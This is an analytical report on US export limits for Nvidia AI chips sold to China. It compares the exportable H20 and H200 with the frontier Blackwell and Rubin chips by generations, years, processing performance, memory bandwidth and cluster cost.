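# How far the Nvidia chips sold to China trail the frontier, and the proposed Blackwell chips for China

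## Nvidia's chip generations and the American limits on sales to China

Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the processors that the world's AI companies use to build and run their models. Since October 2022, the United States government has limited which of these processors Nvidia may sell to customers in China. The limits have changed several times, and Nvidia has usually responded with a cut-down version of a current chip, with just enough performance removed to make it legal. For most of this period, Chinese buyers could therefore legally buy some Nvidia chip, but an older or weaker one than their American competitors could buy.

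From here on, "the frontier chip" means the best Nvidia data-center chip shipping in volume to American customers at a given date. "The exportable chip" means the best one that American rules allow into China at that date, with or without a license.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that the limits target computing power because it is the one ingredient of AI in which the United States has a large lead. He writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity.

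### What an AI chip consists of

The core of an AI chip is the processor die, a piece of silicon a little under three centimeters on a side. It carries thousands of small circuits that multiply and add numbers, which is most of what running a large AI model involves. Recent designs put more than one die in a package. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, has two, and its planned successor has four.

The die has room for only a tiny part of a model. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips beside the die. Two products can be identical except for their memory. The H100 and the H200 use the same die, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The H100 has five stacks of HBM, while the H200 has six of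 a more advanced type.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and die each second, and it often limits how fast a finished model runs. To produce each word or word fragment of an answer, the chip has to read all the weights the model uses for it. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights of one byte each, or 100 gigabytes. An H200 moves 4,800 gigabytes per second, so one pass takes 100 / 4,800 = 0.021 seconds. A single user can then get at most about 48 words or word fragments per second, however fast the die multiplies. Operators get more out of the chip by serving many users with each pass. In training, the chip does far more arithmetic on each number it fetches. According to IFP, memory bandwidth usually limits inference, the running of a finished model, while processing speed usually limits training.

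The example above assumes one byte (8 bits) per weight, but other formats are possible. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store a number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits allows faster arithmetic and leaves less data to move, but it also rounds numbers more coarsely, which causes more calculation errors. Nvidia's Hopper chips calculate in formats down to FP8 and its Blackwell chips down to FP4. A Hopper chip can still store weights in FP4 and do the arithmetic in FP8, which would halve the time for each pass in the example.

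No single chip can train a leading model. By McGuire's figures, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, much faster than any manufacturer improves its chips. Developers therefore split the work among thousands of chips. These must constantly exchange intermediate results, so the links between chips are the third part that matters, after the die and memory.

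Nvidia's own link, NVLink, joins a small group of chips so tightly that they can use each other's memory. The group officially has eight chips in the Hopper generation and 72 in Blackwell, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (March 2026). Slower networks then join the groups into a cluster. In the current product, Nvidia puts 72 Rubin chips and 36 ordinary central processors into one rack and connects the racks by InfiniBand or Ethernet, two kinds of data-center network.

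Clusters can be very large and can mix different chips. In June 2025 the Colossus cluster of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, by IFP's count. A buyer who can get only weaker chips can make up at least some of the difference by buying more of them, if enough are for sale and the links between them are fast enough. American officials had to account for this from the start when writing the export rules.

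### The generations from Ampere to Feynman

Nvidia names each family of data-center chips after a scientist or mathematician. In this report, a "generation" is one of these families, whose chips share an architecture. An upgrade within a family, such as from the H100 to the H200, does not count as a new generation.

| Generation | Flagship chips | Shipping from | Peak speed, trillion operations per second |
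|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 | 312 (FP16) |
| Hopper | H100 | late 2022 | 1,979 (FP8) |
| | H200 | 2024 | 1,979 (FP8) |
| Blackwell | B200 | around the turn of 2025 | 10,000 (FP4) |
| | B300 | second half of 2025 | 15,000 (FP4) |
| Rubin | Rubin | August–October 2026 | 50,000 (FP4) |
| | Rubin Ultra | announced for 2027 | 100,000 (FP4) |
| Feynman | Feynman | announced for 2028 | not announced |

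The speeds from the B200 onward come from The Next Platform. Part of each generation's gain in speed comes from using a shorter number format, so the last column overstates the progress for anyone who does not use that format.

The table gives shipping dates because Nvidia announces chips long before it ships them. Nvidia first showed the name Rubin on a roadmap in June 2024. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) said the Vera Rubin platform, which pairs the Rubin chip with a central processor called Vera, was in full production. In its November 17 results, Nvidia listed the 72-chip Vera Rubin rack as shipped. A fuller copy of the same release, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), names CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among the companies with racks already running.

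Nvidia appears to be selling Vera Rubin in volume. It brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That is a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue of $107.6 billion, and Blackwell presumably still accounts for most of the rest. Rubin is the frontier chip as of December 2026, but only just, and most of the Nvidia chips that American companies received this year are from the previous generation.

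The most direct source on Nvidia's future chips is its *Transcript* (2026) of the March keynote. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, went through Blackwell, Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman in that order but did not say any dates aloud. The Next Platform, reporting on the same roadmap, put Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that both dates still stood after the November call.

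Rubin Ultra's release date is the less certain of the two. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in July that Kyber, the new rack meant to join 144 Rubin Ultra chips, would not ship until 2028, a delay of more than a year. An Nvidia representative told Tom's Hardware (2026), "Our roadmap is intact," but gave no details when asked which roadmap that meant. The chip could still arrive in 2027 in the existing type of rack, though in smaller groups than Nvidia had planned.

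By the count used here, Nvidia introduces a new generation about every two years, which is close to its earlier pace. Blackwell reached customers around the turn of 2025, Rubin in the second half of 2026, and Feynman should follow in 2028. An upgrade comes out in each gap, so there are new chips every year. This count is slower than Huang's description of the roadmap in March as a "brand new architecture" every year, and than IFP's estimate of roughly one generation a year.

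### Total processing performance and performance density

American export rules need a number that lets officials compare chips with different formats. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation, as in manufacturers' data sheets. Manufacturers also advertise higher "sparse" speeds, which a chip reaches by skipping zeros, but these do not count.

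The B300 performs 15,000 trillion operations per second at FP4, which gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. At FP8 it performs 5,000 trillion, which gives 5,000 × 8 = 40,000. Its TPP is the higher figure, 60,000. On most chips the format makes no difference, because halving the bits doubles the speed and the product stays the same. The H200, for example, comes to about 15,800 at both FP8 and FP16. The B300 is an exception because Nvidia gave it extra speed at FP4.

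The Commerce Department drew its first line, in October 2022, around the A100. That chip performs 312 trillion operations per second at FP16, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Under the 2022 rule a chip needed a license for China if it met two conditions together:

- processing performance, by the same multiplication, of 4,800 or more
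- a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more

The rule included the second condition because fast chips with slow links are harder to use in clusters of thousands. But the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links without changing the die. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and it kept the H100's full arithmetic speed for AI work. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China even though its TPP of about 15,800 was more than three times the figure in the rule.

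In October 2023 the department dropped the link condition and brought in a second measure, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the die in square millimeters

Density closes off a different escape. With a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could sell many small chips, each under the limit, and the buyer could combine them into something as powerful as the forbidden product. Small modern chips of this kind have a low TPP but a high density. Under the 2023 rule a data-center chip falls into the strictest class in either of two cases:

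- its TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever its density
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density is 5.92 or more

Chips somewhat below these thresholds fall into a second class with a lighter procedure. This class covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. It uses the large Hopper die, 814 square millimeters, with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9, just under 3.2. The rule no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia restored it to the full 900 gigabytes per second. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth either, and the H20's 4,000 gigabytes per second is higher than the H100's. The H20's low arithmetic capacity makes it a poor chip for training, but its memory is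 good for inference.

The 2023 rule contains several thresholds, so published comparisons with "the threshold" can be confusing. McGuire put the H200 at nine times the permitted processing power, and IFP put it at almost ten times. Both figures fit the threshold of 1,600, since the H200's TPP of 15,832 is 9.9 times that. The H200 has 3.3 times the TPP of the 4,800 threshold and 6.7 times that of the H20, the strongest chip that actually passed. The thresholds have also stayed the same while Nvidia's chips have become more powerful. At its announced FP4 speed, Rubin has a TPP of 200,000, more than 40 times the 4,800 threshold.

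### Which chip was exportable, and when

| From | Exportable chip | TPP | Link speed, GB per second | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the 2022 rule | A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| November 2022 | A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| March 2023 | H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 |
| October 2023 | only much weaker chips | | | |
| early 2024 | H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |
| April 2025 | only much weaker chips | | | |
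| July 2025 | H20, with a license | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |
| December 2025 | H200, with a license | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 |

The arithmetic speed of the best chip Nvidia could lawfully sell to China fell and then recovered. The H800 of early 2023 was as fast as the H200 of December 2025, but for most of the time between them the best lawful chip had less than a sixth of that speed.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a license for the H20, even though the chip complied with the 2023 thresholds, and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. This made memory bandwidth a separate criterion, and McGuire lists it and TPP as the two properties that the controls restrict. In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licenses for the H20, and it issued the first ones in August.

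President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and a January 2026 rule allowed licenses case by case. The US has not approved any Blackwell chip for China, including the B30A, a proposed cut-down version. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan. She gave no reason. The H200 is still the exportable chip in December 2026, because "exportable" refers to what the rules allow, not what Nvidia ships.

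## Three ways to count how far behind a chip is

In December 2026, the exportable chip, the H200, is two generations behind Rubin, the frontier chip, and was released about two years earlier. It has a ninth of Rubin's TPP and a quarter of its memory bandwidth. These measures of the gap do not rise and fall together. In early 2024, for example, the exportable chip was from the same generation as the frontier chip but had less than a sixth of its TPP.

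The three measures are:

- Generations behind: the number of generations from the exportable chip to the frontier chip.
- Years behind: the release date of the frontier chip minus the release date of the exportable chip. The release date is when customers first received the chip, not when Nvidia announced it.
- Performance behind: the frontier chip's figure divided by the exportable chip's figure. The figure can be TPP or memory bandwidth, so there are two ratios. A ratio of 1 means that the chips are level, and a ratio below 1 means that the exportable chip is better.

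When the gap is counted in years, a cut-down chip's release date can understate how far behind it is. Nvidia began selling the H20, a cut-down H100, in early 2024, more than a year after the H100 itself. It makes more sense to date a cut-down chip by the full chip Nvidia derived it from, which for the H20 means late 2022.

### The lag at each change in the exportable chip

| Date | Exportable chip | Frontier chip | Generations behind | Years behind | TPP ratio | Memory bandwidth ratio |
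|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the 2022 rule | A100 | A100 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| November 2022 | A800 | A100 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| March 2023 | H800 | H100 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| October 2023 | only much weaker chips | H100 | – | – | – | – |
| early 2024 | H20 | H100 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| April 2025 | only much weaker chips | B200 | – | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | H20, with a license | B200 | 1 | about 2 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
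| December 2025 | H200, with a license | B300 | 1 | about 1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| December 2026 | H200, with a license | Rubin | 2 | about 2 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

The biggest single change in the TPP ratio came with President Trump's announcement of December 8, 2025, which left the count of generations unchanged. Just before the announcement, the exportable chip was the H20 and the frontier chip was the B300, which has 60,000 / 2,368 = 25 times the H20's TPP. Afterward, the exportable chip was the H200 and the ratio was 3.8. The H20 and the H200 both belong to the Hopper generation, so the exportable chip stayed one generation behind. The lag in years fell from almost three to about one, while the memory bandwidth ratio fell only from 2.0 to 1.7.

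The A800 and the H800 were level with the frontier by all three measures, but none of the measures includes the speed of the links between chips, which was lower for both. A company that wanted to train a model on thousands of these chips in 2023 was therefore behind the frontier, and how far behind depended on how well its engineers could work around the slow links.

The choice of frontier chip also takes some judgment. The table uses the A100 for November 2022 because the H100 had only just begun to ship. Measured against the H100, the A800 would be one generation and about two years behind, with a TPP ratio of 3.2. The same question comes up for December 2026, because Nvidia made its first revenue shipments of Vera Rubin racks only in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. If the B300 were used as the frontier chip instead,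 the figures would match those for December 2025.

Release dates are also less precise than they look. IFP dates the H200 to March 2024 in two passages of its report on Hopper chips and to late 2024 in a third. The H200 is 2.4 years behind Rubin by the first date and about 1.8 years behind by the second. Its memory dates from 2024, but it uses the H100's die, so its arithmetic speed dates from late 2022, almost four years before Rubin.

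### The H200 against the B300 and Rubin

The performance ratio depends heavily on the number format. In the table below, speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

| | H200 | B300 | Rubin | B300 / H200 | Rubin / H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP16 | 990 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Speed in FP8 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Speed in FP4 | 1,979 (in FP8) | 15,000 | 35,000 | 7.6 | 17.7 |
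| TPP | 15,832 | 60,000 | 140,000 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB per second | 4,800 | 8,000 | 19,200 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

FP8 gives the most direct comparison, because all three chips calculate in it:

- B300 against H200: 5,000 / 1,979 = 2.5
- Rubin against H200: 17,500 / 1,979 = 8.8

The B300 figure is for the version Nvidia sells in 72-chip racks. The version in eight-chip servers is about a tenth slower, by IFP's figures, which lowers the first ratio to 2.3.

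FP4 is harder, since the H200 has to do the arithmetic in FP8. If the newer chips can do the same job entirely in FP4, the right comparison is between their FP4 speed and the H200's FP8 speed:

- B300 against H200: 15,000 / 1,979 = 7.6
- Rubin against H200: 35,000 / 1,979 = 17.7

The Rubin speed used here is lower than the 50,000 trillion operations per second that Nvidia announced. Nvidia's specification page lists 50,000 as the speed with sparsity and 35,000 as the speed without it. Rubin's TPP under the export rules is therefore 35,000 × 4 = 140,000, which is 29 times the threshold of 4,800. Using the sparse speed would give a TPP of 200,000 and make Rubin appear 25 times as fast as the H200.

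TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so one FP4 operation counts for half as much as one FP8 operation. The resulting ratio of 3.8 falls between the B300's advantages in the two formats and suits few actual users. If a developer can do its work in FP4, each operation is about as useful as an FP8 operation would have been, and the B300 is 7.6 times as fast. Otherwise, the extra FP4 speed is useless and the B300 is only 2.5 times as fast. For this reason, IFP warns that TPP can mislead when chips come from different generations. As of December 2025, IFP had found no leading model known to have been trained in a way that used Blackwell's full FP4 speed, so 2.5 was closer to the truth for training in that period. The problem is smaller for Rubin, because its FP4 speed is exactly double its FP8 speed and both formats therefore give the same TPP.

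The gap is smaller in longer number formats. Rubin is only four times as fast as the H200 in FP16, because Nvidia put most of the additional computing power into FP8 and FP4. IFP noted that in 2025 developers still trained most models in 16-bit formats. A developer who continued to do so would get a speedup of less than half the TPP ratio.

Memory bandwidth does not depend on the format, but the specification can change. Wccftech published an earlier table of Rubin's specifications that listed 22,000 gigabytes per second, or 4.6 times the H200's bandwidth. Nvidia's page now lists 19,200, or 4.0 times.

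### Why a fixed permission ages

The H200's legal status has hardly changed since Trump announced its approval in December 2025. Nvidia halted shipments despite American approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The November 2026 rules described in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) restrict remote access to advanced chips, which is separate from export licensing.

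Over the same twelve months, the H200 went from one generation behind to two. Its TPP ratio rose from 3.8 to 8.8 and its bandwidth ratio from 1.7 to 4.0. These ratios divide the frontier chip's figure by the exportable chip's figure. Permission to export a named chip fixes only the exportable chip's figure, so the ratios rise each time Nvidia ships a better frontier chip. The FP8 ratio rose even more, from 2.5 to 8.8, because Rubin improved on the B300 by more in FP8 than in FP4.

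Frontier TPP rose from 4,992 with the A100 in 2020 to 140,000 with Rubin in 2026, a factor of 28 in about six years, or roughly 1.7 times per year. At that rate, the ratio of frontier TPP to any fixed chip's TPP doubles about every 15 months. Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly, from about 2,000 to 19,200 gigabytes per second, or roughly 1.5 times per year. A fixed export permission should therefore lose value more slowly for running models than for training them, although 2026 did not fit this pattern.

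The lag stays the same for months, then grows when a new chip ships, but the three measures don't always grow at the same time. If Rubin Ultra doubles Rubin's speed, as Nvidia has announced, its release will raise the H200's TPP ratio to about 18. It won't increase the number of generations behind, because Rubin Ultra belongs to the same generation as Rubin. That number will rise only when Feynman ships, which Nvidia plans for 2028.

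Chips can also fall further behind between approval and delivery. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan. By then Nvidia was selling Rubin in volume. The H200 was one generation behind when Trump approved it, but by the end of that quarter buyers were getting chips two generations behind.

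An H200 does as much work in December 2026 as it did a year earlier, but it falls further behind the frontier, which matters to anyone who wants to train models as large as the leading ones. McGuire puts the growth of the largest training runs at 4.2 times per year. To keep up, a developer that always buys the frontier chip, and so gets about 1.7 times the TPP per chip each year, needs about 2.5 times as many chips each year (4.2 / 1.7). A developer restricted to the H200 needs 4.2 times as many. This assumes that both use their chips equally well and that training times stay the same.

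A chip may also reach a point where developers stop using it for their largest models. IFP found that developers had used recent generations to train leading models for roughly four years on average. Four years after the H100's release was late 2026, just as Rubin arrived. The H200 could last longer because it has better memory, and IFP thought it might be used for leading models well beyond 2026.

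### The H20 against the H100

The H20 is the hardest chip to place with any single measure. It is from the same generation as the H100, but in FP8 it performs 296 trillion operations per second, 15 percent of the H100's 1,979 trillion. In arithmetic it resembles a much older chip. Its TPP of 2,368 is under half that of the A100 from 2020 and not far above the 2,000 of the V100, which Nvidia released in 2017 and IFP lists as needing no export license. Yet the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350.

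For training, a developer would need 6.7 H20s to match the peak speed of one H100. For running a finished model, the number depends on the task.

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of either the H100 (80 gigabytes) or the H20 (96 gigabytes). Running the model takes two steps, which IFP calls "prefill" and "decode". In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

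Decode is faster on the H20. Each token requires one pass through the weights:

- H20: 70 / 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds, or 57 tokens per second
- H100: 70 / 3,350 = 0.0209 seconds, or 48 tokens per second

Prefill is much faster on the H100. Each token of the prompt takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, which is 140 billion operations. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 1,400 trillion:

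- H20: 1,400 / 296 = 4.7 seconds
- H100: 1,400 / 1,979 = 0.7 seconds

To process the 10,000-token prompt and write a 500-token answer, the H20 takes 13.5 seconds and the H100 takes 11.2. With a 1,000-token prompt, the H20 takes 9.2 seconds and the H100 takes 10.5. At these peak speeds, the H20 finishes sooner whenever the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer. The H20 therefore has the advantage for models that write out long chains of reasoning, and the H100 for work such as summarizing long documents.

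This comparison is for one user at a time. When a chip serves many users together, it reads the weights once per pass for all of them, but each additional user requires more arithmetic. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, when it produces about 2,100 tokens per second in total. The H100 matches that total at about 44 users and can in principle reach almost seven times the H20's maximum.

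In practice it may not get that far on a single chip, because each user's conversation also takes up memory. After loading this model, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left and the H20 has 26. IFP describes this bottleneck on the H100 for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of the same size, and reports that the H200's larger memory doubles the number of tokens produced. Operators can avoid the problem by splitting a model across several chips. The H20 is clearly weaker for training and for large batches of users, but slightly better for small batches with long answers, so a ratio of 6.7 or 0.8 alone would be misleading.

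The same difficulty arises one generation later with the proposed B30A, a Blackwell chip with about half the B300's performance. According to McGuire's figures, the older H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

### The H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip

American officials have also used a fourth method, which is to rank the chips. On July 15, 2025, just after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips. "I think fourth best is where we've come out," he said, according to Fortune (2025). Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* reports that he described the H20 as "the fourth one down". The same day, David Sacks, then the White House's AI lead, called the H20 a "deprecated chip", according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best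 Chips to China, Sacks Says*.

A ranking counts how many products are better than the one in question. Lutnick probably had the B200, the H200 and the H100 in mind as the three better ones. The H20's place changes, however, with the property that decides the order. Among Nvidia's flagship chips from Ampere to Blackwell, the order in July 2025 was:

| Property | H20's place | Chips ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
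| Generation | second, level with the H100 and H200 | B200 |
| Memory bandwidth | third | B200, H200 |
| TPP, Hopper and Blackwell only | fourth | B200, H200, H100 |
| TPP, including Ampere | fifth | B200, H200, H100, A100 |

"Fourth best" is thus a fair description by one reasonable count, but the ranking doesn't show how far apart the chips are. The H100 and H200 have identical TPP, while the B200, at the top, has 17 times the TPP of the H20.

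Lutnick's ranking also compares the H20 only with other American chips. Three days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected to the sales in a letter to him, saying the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could make. Both statements could be true, since a chip can be well behind the American frontier and still be better than what the buyer can get at home. The committee's claim also depends on the measure. By IFP's figures, it was right about memory bandwidth, where Huawei's best chip had a fifth less than the H20, but wrong about arithmetic, where Huawei's chip had about five times the H20's TPP.

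A chip's rank can fall without any change to the chip or the rules. In December 2025 the H200 was third by TPP, behind the B300 and the B200. It fell to fourth when Rubin began to ship, the same rank Lutnick gave the H20. The frontier chip had 16.9 times the H20's TPP when he ranked it, and now has 8.8 times the H200's.

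## What one generation is worth in a data center

The ratios so far compare individual chips. In a cluster, chips with half the speed can match faster ones if the buyer can get twice as many for the same money and connect them well. Price-performance, the computing performance a buyer gets per dollar, is therefore the more useful measure for a data center.

The B30A would reportedly have half the B300's performance and cost about $22,500, compared with about $53,000 for a B300. It would therefore deliver almost a fifth more performance per dollar spent on chips. But a cluster also needs servers, cables, switches and electricity, which make weaker chips more expensive to use.

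### The cost of a matching cluster

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates what it would cost to match a B300 cluster with B30As. It starts from data that Epoch AI, a research organization, collected on 41 clusters used for leading models. Servers account for 71 percent of such a cluster's cost over its life, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent. The B30A cluster needs twice as many chips, which changes each part differently:

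- Servers cost 1.1 times as much. IFP had no server prices for either chip, so it scaled up from the chip prices. An eight-chip H200 server costs about 10 times as much as one H200, but an H20 server costs 13 times as much as one H20, because the rest of the server costs about the same whichever chip is in it. This gives $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server, or 55 percent. Two B30A servers then cost 1.1 times as much as one B300 server.
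- Networking costs 2 times as much, because each chip needs its own connections.
- Energy costs 0.8 times as much, because IFP assumes that a B300 server draws 2.4 times the power of a B30A server (2 / 2.4 = 0.83).

The total is 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24, or about a quarter more than the B300 cluster.

The energy figure is the least certain because IFP based its factor of 2.4 on the H200 and the H20. The H20 is a full-size die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, whereas the B30A would reportedly be half of a B300 and might use half the power. Even then, the total would rise only to 1.26. The price matters much more. If a B30A server cost 70 percent as much as a B300 server, the total would be 1.45.

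For the H200, IFP used cloud rental prices as a stand-in for purchase prices. The table gives IFP's inputs for eight-chip servers, with speeds in quadrillions of operations per second. The last two columns show the results of applying the B30A formula to these inputs, leaving out the extra layers of switches that very large clusters need.

| Server | Speed | Rent per hour | Maximum power | Servers to match one B300 server | Cost of a matching cluster |
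|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 36 (FP8) | $41.24 | 15.1 kW | 1 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 16 (FP8) | $22.58 | 10.2 kW | 2.25 | 1.45 |
| A100 | 5 (FP16) | $11.00 | 6.5 kW | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| V100 | 1 (FP16) | $3.76 | 3.5 kW | 36 | 10 |

IFP rounds the H200 figure for training in FP8 to 50 percent extra. The H200 compares better for running models, because its servers give about 10 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar of rent than B300 servers.

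By this calculation, training costs about 1.5 times as much on chips one generation behind, three times as much on chips two behind, and ten times as much on chips three behind. Much of the increase comes from networking. The V100 servers would cost only 3.3 times as much as the B300 servers they replace, but networking would cost 36 times as much because there are 36 times as many chips to connect.

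Rubin was not yet on sale when IFP made its estimates. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (July 2026) put the cost of owning and running a Rubin chip at $3.57 per hour in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, puts the H200 at $1.22. Rubin is 8.8 times as fast as the H200 in FP8 and costs 2.9 times as much, so the same training work costs about three times as much on H200s. This agrees with the figure for the A100, which is also two generations behind the chip it is compared with.

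### Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold gain

A 50 percent premium is hard to square with Nvidia's marketing, which says that Blackwell runs models 30 times faster than the H200. The claim is about the GB200, a pair of B200s with a central processor, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked chips. IFP breaks the 30 down into several factors:

- Number format, 2 times. Nvidia ran the Blackwell chips in FP4 and the H200s in FP8. The GB200 is twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8.
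- Links between chips, 3.5 times. Nvidia's test spread one large model over as many as 64 chips, but H200 servers link only eight chips tightly. In Nvidia's own chart, the H200's output drops from 24 to 17 tokens per second when the model spreads beyond 8 chips, from 11.5 to 8.5 beyond 16, and from 5.5 to 3 beyond 32. Multiplying the three drops leaves 29 percent of the original output.
- Price, 2.5 times. The claim is per chip, and H200s are cheaper.

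The remaining advantage is 30 / (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) = 1.7. If users can accept slow answers, at about four tokens per second, the links account for a factor of 6 instead of 3.5 and the advantage disappears. But industry experts told IFP that large models at normal commercial speeds cost 2.5 to 5 times as much to run on H200s in ordinary eight-chip servers. IFP's range of 1 to 5 times comes from these cases.

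The figure of 1.7 is probably too favorable to the H200. It assumes the buyer can link far more than eight H200s tightly. Nvidia advertised such a system in 2023 but no longer seems to sell it, and IFP only speculates that Chinese engineers could build one. The price factor also looks too high, since by IFP's own rental figures a B200 server costs 1.6 times as much as an H200 server, not 2.5 times. Using 1.6 raises the B200's remaining advantage from 1.7 to 2.7.

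### Measured results

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), published two months after IFP's report, presents SemiAnalysis's tests on nearly 1,000 chips. The tests ran DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, and measured output at different speeds per user. At 116 tokens per second per user, a GB200 rack using FP4 produced up to 98 times as many tokens per chip as H100s using FP8. After accounting for cost, Blackwell's advantage ranged from 9.7 times at 40 tokens per second to 65 times at 116. SemiAnalysis had criticized Nvidia's 30-times claim in 2024, but *InferenceX v2* concluded that Nvidia had promised too little.

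These ratios are much less relevant to the H200. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, the H100 costs between 2.3 and 4.7 times as much per token as the H200. The ratios also grow very large near a chip's top speed, because the cost of the whole machine is then split among only a few users.

Several tests compare Blackwell with the H200 directly. SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek R1 in FP8 on both, using eight-chip B300 servers in one comparison and GB300 racks in another. The cloud company CloudRift ran three other models on H200 and B200 servers for *Blackwell Dominates*. Nvidia published its own comparison in its *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*.

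| Tester | Blackwell system | Tokens per second per user | H200 cost per token, relative to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudRift | B200, eight-chip server | not fixed | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| SemiAnalysis | B300, eight-chip server | 50 | 2.0 |
| | | 89 | 1.5 |
| | | 128 | 0.9 |
| SemiAnalysis | GB300, 72-chip rack | 59 | 4.5 |
| | | 98 | 8.0 |
| | | 136 | 8.1 |
| Nvidia | GB300, 72-chip rack | 116 | 35 |

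In eight-chip servers, the H200 is at most twice as expensive as Blackwell, well within IFP's range. Compared with a Blackwell rack, it is about eight times as expensive, which is outside that range. The rack figure is less certain than the server figure because SemiAnalysis warns that its method of counting chips can make such comparisons uneven. Nvidia's figure of 35 is for a single speed that suits the rack unusually well. In the same Nvidia table, Blackwell provides only twice as many operations per dollar.

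The results for Rubin so far come from MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark. Nvidia published figures for the H200 and GB300 in September 2025, though the H200 result was unofficial. The September 2026 round added preview results for Rubin. The table shows tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek R1.

| Test | H200, 2025 | GB300, 2025 | GB300, 2026 | Rubin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed requirement | 1,253 | 5,842 | 9,393 | 16,435 |
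| At least 12.5 tokens per second per user | 556 | 2,907 | 7,042 | 16,332 |
| At least 67 tokens per second per user | – | – | 3,612 | 9,066 |

Rubin is 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as the GB300 in these tests. Its largest lead in the round was on a model that handles images as well as text, where it was 3.7 times as fast, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. A Rubin chip costs about 1.5 times as much per hour, so it gives 1.2 to 1.7 times as many tokens per dollar on DeepSeek R1. Ibarra and colleagues found a larger gain for users who want fast answers. They calculated from early results by CoreWeave, a cloud company, that Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper than the GB200 at up to 100 tokens per second and 3 times cheaper at 200. CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not checked the results.

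The GB300 became 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast within a year because Nvidia improved its software. The H200 seems to have less room for such gains. Patel and colleagues found that the H200's results on one common setup had not changed in four months, because they were already close to the theoretical peak. A new generation's lead can therefore keep growing after its release.

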